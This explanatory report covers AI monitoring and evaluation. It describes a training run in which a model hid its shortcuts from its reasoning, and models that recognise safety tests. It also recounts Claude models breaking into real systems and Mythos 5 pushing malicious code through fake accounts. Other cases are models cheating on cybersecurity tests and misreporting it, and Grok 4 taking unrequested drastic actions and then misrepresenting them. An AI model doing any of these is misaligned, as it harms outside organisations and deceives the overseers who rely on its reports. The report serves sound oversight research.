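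*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them on the open internet. A judge that relied on those instructions could have graded a real break-in as part of the exercise. A web address in the transcript might suggest that the target was real, but assessing the damage requires evidence from the affected system.

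### The penalty that reached Google's reasoning text

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

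| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

With the penalty in place, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before. A judge that read only the reasoning would have rated the penalty as effective.

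The 61% fall in the first figure probably means that the model wrote far fewer words about shortcuts while still mentioning most of them. A 61% fall in the number of shortcuts mentioned wouldn't fit the other two figures. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 88.8, and a 61% fall would leave 34.6. If those were the 63.6% of shortcuts that it still mentioned at the end, the total would have dropped to about 54, although the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts. If the total instead rose by 26%, to 126, the number mentioned fell only to about 80, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Both calculations are rough, because a sign of a shortcut isn't the same as a shortcut, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises in both.

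A judge that detects shortcuts only when the model mentions them can't have a higher recall than the share of shortcuts the model mentions. That share fell from 88.8% to 63.6% during training. Even if the model had taken shortcuts equally often throughout, a judge that caught every mention would have detected 28% fewer shortcuts by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, as the theory of training against partial observations would suggest. But a small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites this case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties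 that let people monitor models, through their written reasoning and in other ways, are weakening.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean audit will make it look safer than it is. Developers increasingly acknowledge this problem. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

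The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge then scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This method can detect suspicion that a model never put into words, which a judge with only the transcript would miss.

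The main criticism of the audit is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, and suspicion prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of them. The rate in the remaining 57% would be about 1.75%, a modest correction. But if the model was most suspicious in the situations where it was most likely to misbehave, the rate without suspicion could be much higher.

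To make Petri's situations more realistic, Anthropic used a classifier to flag implausible messages from the auditor and have them rewritten before the target saw them. It also revised the seeds by hand, for instance by adding background so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two methods together reduced measured test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revised seeds alone. The researchers had worked on reducing openly stated suspicion, and had no concrete evidence of how much unstated suspicion fell.

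The changes also lowered several models' scores for drastic action on their own initiative, partly because the test had become less provocative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, so some targets missed or ignored them. They considered this a likelier explanation than better behaviour.

Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, either. In July 2026 UK AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment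 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

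XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. A transcript of good behaviour could look the same either way, so settling the question would take evidence from inside the models or from settings they don't believe are tests.

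### Detected cases as a lower bound

UK AISI's report on cheating shows a good way to present results from an incomplete detector. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. An automated monitor checked each run's reasoning and actions for steps that broke the rules or went outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

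The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They are right to still call the results "lower-bound estimates" of detected attempts, because the hand-found examples can't include kinds of cheating that people also overlook. Asking the models wasn't reliable either. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and didn't consistently admit to it, much as agents often misreport whether they have finished a task.

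A count of flags is a lower bound on cheating only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of runs and people confirm nine in ten of those flags. Then at least 9% of runs involved cheating. If the monitor detects only three quarters of real cases, the true figure is 12%. A lower bound can't safely rank models, since the model with fewer detected attempts may cheat in ways the monitor detects less often. The same caution applies to UK AISI's finding that more capable models showed no clear tendency to attempt cheating more often.

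UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. The qualification is necessary because the review would not include any cheating that reviewers failed to detect.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that a search can miss cases before any judge reads them. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August 2026 the company discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and a scan of those found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents again and no others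 as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small test of recall. Even if they were a random sample, a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. They also all came from exercises built by the same outside company, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident nobody has found.

### The case for these audits

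Despite these gaps, automated audits find failures, and they cover far more situations than people could stage and read by hand. At Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In *Petri 2.0*, Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. The researchers read the transcripts behind that score and found that the model repeatedly took drastic action nobody had requested, then misrepresented it when questioned.

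If the judge flags a lie, anyone with the transcript can check it by comparing the model's action with the sentence that supposedly misdescribes it. If the two match, the reader can dismiss the flag. This check doesn't depend on how accurate the judge is in general, or on knowing what the model was thinking. A clean result is harder to check because there is no specific passage to look at. The reader would have to reread everything the judge passed, and still wouldn't see what the transcripts leave out.

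It is harder to say whether a confirmed failure in a staged situation predicts failures in real use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, records disagreement about whether evidence from situations designed to tempt a model is meaningful. It also concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, though their foundations are likely to weaken. The July incident gives some support to those who take staged failures seriously, because Mythos 5 carried out attacks in the original exercise, which involved real people, and also in the simulated versions.

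Findings from transcripts have also changed a developer's conclusions about its own models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.
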